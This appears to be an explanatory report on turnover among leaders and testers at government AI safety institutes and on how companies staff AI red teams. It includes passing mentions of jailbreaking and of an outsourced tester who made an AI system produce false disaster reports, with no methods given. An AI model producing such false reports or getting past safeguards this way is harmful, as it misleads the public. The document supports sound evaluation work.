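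Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, went from specialist to something closer to a generalist during a fairly short stay there. He left Google DeepMind to join as a research director in April 2024 and announced his departure about two years later, for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that about 80% of his technical advice was initially on one narrow area, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% of it was broad, and he spent most of his time moving between research teams.

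Other leaders left their posts soon afterwards. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ after less than a year. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. In September Jade Leung announced that she would step back as full-time chief technology officer at the end of the month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November, de Zoete and Burnikell were both signing as directors in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

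Three of the five leaders the AI Security Institute (AISI) had listed by name before these changes had left their full-time posts by October. AISI has also changed ministries and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

AISI kept some continuity through this change. Irving remains an adviser, Leung became vice-chair, and de Zoete had helped to set up the institute. A new director who wants to know why AISI dropped a particular test in 2024 has people to ask. The June advert also set a minimum stay of three years for the director, but described this as an expectation that binds neither side, so it gives a new director's team little assurance that the director will stay.

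### The US institute

The American body opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she had been appointed a year earlier and had reached the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

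The institute's staff then came close to losing their jobs. On the new administration's first day, a memo suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are easier to dismiss than other civil servants. These are mostly new recruits, but people who have moved between agencies or been promoted can also count. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation.

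NIST did not carry out the mass firing. In early March 2025 it dismissed 73 probationary employees, of whom 42 worked on its semiconductor programme and none were technical staff (Axios, 2025). *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) attributes the AI safety institute's survival to pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and the technical expertise of its staff.

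The episode is also rare evidence of tenure at an institute. Federal probation typically lasts a year, so if nearly everyone was on probation, most of the staff had probably been there for less than a year. The institute was little more than a year old, so this reflects its growth rather than how fast people left. The episode also shows that relying on newcomers is risky however skilled they are, because a government that wants to cut staff quickly will start with the people who are easiest to fire.

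Contract terms can limit tenure. CAISI advertised for research engineers and scientists to join its Agent Security team and look for weaknesses in AI systems, partly through hands-on red teaming. The agency could extend an appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It could also require a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person served the public interest.

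A four-year limit affects a team differently from a steady flow of resignations. The table compares hypothetical teams of constant size whose members' start dates are spread evenly.

| How people leave | Average stay | Over two years' service | Over four years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% resign each year, no limit | 4 years | 56% | 32% |
| Everyone stays exactly four years | 4 years | 50% | None |
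| 30% resign each year, and the rest leave after four years | 2.5 years | 33% | None |

The first two teams have the same average stay, but only the first has any veterans. A limit makes testers leave after the same length of time, however good they are. In practice, a good tester might get a new appointment after the four years, so the limit in the advert is less strict than the one in the table.

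The EU has a similar limit. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has recruited technology specialists as contract agents. EU staff rules allow the Commission to employ most such agents for no more than six years in total. If everyone stayed for six years, two-thirds of a team with steady turnover would have more than two years' service, but the office would still lose its longest-serving specialists as they reached the limit.

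Applicants for the advertised American red team post needed a year of specialised experience in building AI systems, adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on AI models) or cybersecurity. A degree couldn't substitute for it. The job mainly requires skill in attacking systems, whereas the British virologist has to be able to recognise dangerous biology.

On its careers page, which it updated at the end of September 2026, CAISSI lists six small teams:

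- Agent Security
- Applied Systems
- Chem/Bio
- Cyber
- Frontier Assessment
- Partnerships

The Chem/Bio and Cyber teams each specialise in a subject, while Frontier Assessment measures the general abilities of American and foreign models. The teams often work together, so a generalist who notices something odd in a model's answers about chemistry can ask a specialist. None of the six teams was hiring.

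Money limits what CAISI, the American institute, can do. Its 2026 funding was about $15 million, roughly a sixth of that of Britain's AISI, which had more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If AISI had about 200 people, CAISI had fewer than 70.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 that the US body would need $84 million a year to do everything the government had asked of it. It assumed a salary of about $195,000 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and said the government would have to pay senior researchers more to compete with industry. It also suggested borrowing staff temporarily from other agencies, but called this a piecemeal solution. Tests that require knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would probably be done through partnerships with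 agencies that already employ such experts.

The estimate assumes that a government can hire many engineers to build its tests and later move them to other work, because the tests can run for years without major changes. The software that runs the tests may last that long, but the attacks are less likely to, since those that Mitra developed on one generation of Gemma models mostly failed to get harmful answers from the other generations. A team that moved all its test builders elsewhere might also have nobody left who remembered why a particular answer key was doubtful.

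One crude comparison of the two institutes' findings comes from Transformer, which noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This can't show whether longer service helps, because AISI had more people, more money and apparently more influence within its own government, and nobody has published how long either institute's testers had been doing the work. CAISI may also have reported flaws that the companies didn't include in their documentation.

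### Leaders who leave and testers who leave

The American body changed directors often in 2026, but that does not mean its testers changed just as fast. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, attributes the removal to his work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. Axios' *Scoop* reported that, according to a Commerce Department official, Fall's appointment had always been meant to be temporary.

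The technical leadership was steadier. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety under the Biden administration, according to NIST. Transformer reported that Christiano still held the post in July 2026, at least a year and a half later. By then, Kelly, Burns and Fall had all left or were about to leave.

| Person | Role | Time in the role |
|---|---|---|
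| Elizabeth Kelly | First director, US institute | About a year |
| Collin Burns | Director, CAISI | Four days |
| Chris Fall | Director, CAISI | Three months |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US institute and CAISI | At least a year and a half by July 2026 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, AISI | Less than a year |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, AISI | About two years |

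An institute is more likely to lose practical knowledge when testers leave than when its director does. Testers know how to jailbreak a model, for example, or which innocent-looking questions have made medical chatbots give wrong doses. Directors mainly affect which risks the institute tests for, whether developers give it access and what happens to the results. Frequent changes of director may still lead testers to leave sooner, since people may be less willing to build a career in an office whose head changes every few months.

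The clearest recent change in the United States came in June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reported. Even a veteran tester can't do much about a finding that isn't released, however good the test was. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), former officials were describing an informal arrangement for staff to report to a White House office, and critics feared that it could lead to findings being softened or suppressed. Others thought it might bring the body more money and influence.

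ABC News also mentions departures from the body but doesn't say how many people left or what jobs they held. Without those details, we can infer almost nothing from the leadership changes about how long American testers stay on average. The same is true in Britain, where three prominent people changed roles at an institute with more than 100 technical staff.

It also matters whether an organisation planned for its testers to leave. An institute that rotates people can decide who moves, arrange a handover and keep the subject covered, but it cannot choose who resigns. Suppose 12 testers work in four subject groups of three, and three testers leave each year. A planned rotation can take each of them from a different group. If three people resign at random, there is a 51% chance that at least one group loses two or more members.

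Resignations also lack a benefit that Hertzberg and colleagues found at the Argentine bank, where loan officers became more honest as a scheduled change approached. A tester who resigns with a month's notice hasn't spent the past year expecting a successor to check the work. Attrition still brings in someone with a fresh view, but only once the vacancy is filled, which can take six months.

### What companies hire for

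In September 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, cut at least 500 jobs from the team that labels and writes training material for the model. Most of the workers laid off were generalists, and the company said it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold. These workers mainly helped to train Grok rather than test it, but much of the job is judging whether an answer is good, a skill evaluators also need.

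xAI's decision makes some sense, because as models get better at everyday tasks, ordinary readers find fewer mistakes in their answers, while a specialist may still notice a wrong dose or a flawed proof. But xAI didn't publish a comparison of the errors its generalists and specialists had caught, so this is a business decision rather than a research finding.

Replacing generalists with specialists also trades tenure for subject knowledge. When a team grows tenfold, at least 90% of its members are new, however much medicine or physics they know. Some of the generalists who left may have known how Grok behaves better than anyone who replaced them, and that knowledge would have helped new specialists in their first few weeks.

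In September 2023, OpenAI invited outside experts in many fields to join a red-teaming network that it could call on while developing new models and products. It had previously recruited outside experts for particular releases, such as GPT-4. Not every member works on every model, and the company said that a member might contribute as few as five to ten hours a year.

That arrangement gives a company access to far more subjects than it could afford to cover with employees. It also makes years of membership a poor measure of experience. Someone who tests for ten hours a year over five years has done 50 hours of red teaming, less than an employee does in two weeks, and is still close to a beginner at provoking failures despite an early joining date.

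Microsoft's red team mixes the two approaches by calling in specialists only when it needs them. Its core members can build up attack skills that a visiting physician or psychologist doesn't need.

### Who the red teamers are

Interviews are harder to interpret than job adverts. More than half of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had under a year's experience, which could happen in a fast-growing field even if few people left. The researchers also recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, which may have favoured young people. Their average age was 26.

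Only five of the 17 were internal red teamers in the ordinary sense. Three were engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job, one was a product manager with some responsibility for it, two worked for outsourcing firms, five were university researchers and one was an outside expert on risk. The teams ranged from four people to about 50.

A tester assigned to a subject may not know it well. A 28-year-old engineer who doubled as a red teamer tested a system for psychological therapy, and another engineer tested one for fashion. Both would count as specialists if staff were sorted by the product they test. They may have learned a lot on the job, but an engineer who has tested a therapy chatbot for a year still lacks a therapist's sense of which replies could harm a patient.

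One outsourcing firm recruited what it called "high-quality users", who were especially aggressive in trying to break AI systems, and placed them among its professional testers. It wanted their skill at attacking systems, and perhaps also habits that a professional would have unlearned.

Several of the red teamers also helped fix the problems they found. This gives them better feedback than filing a report and hearing nothing more, though a tester who designed a fix may be reluctant to show that it doesn't work.

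Companies' schedules can also keep service short. Red teaming often took place after a product was finished and just before its release, which creates a brief need for many testers followed by a lull. A company with one release a year might reasonably prefer contractors, who then take what they have learned to their next client. Automated tools did little to even out the workload. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

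Managers don't always welcome the results. One outsourced tester described making an AI system produce false reports of weather disasters. The client's leaders at first thought the reports might attract attention to the product on social media, but later they became furious and ordered the testers to stop, because they wanted the defending side to win. An experienced tester might have handled those managers better, or might have learned not to look for failures that would upset them.

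Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in their interviews that a red teamer's discipline can affect how they frame the task. A company that replaces a departing sociologist with a computer scientist may therefore change what its team looks for, even if the job title and the exit rate stay the same. Neither set of interviews measured how many failures anyone found.

### The missing record

No AI safety institute appears to publish detection rates by its testers' length of service. An institute of AISI's size could produce a first estimate without much trouble by planting ten failures in an unfamiliar model and asking 20 testers with more than two years' service and 20 with less than one to search for them. If the veterans found 50% of the failures and the newcomers 40%, the gap would be about twice its standard error, just enough to distinguish it from chance. Large differences in skill within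 each group would make the gap harder to detect.

The veterans would still be people who chose to stay, but the institute could partly correct for this by giving every recruit a similar test in the first week and comparing each person's later results with their first. It would also learn whether the people who resigned had been its better or worse testers.
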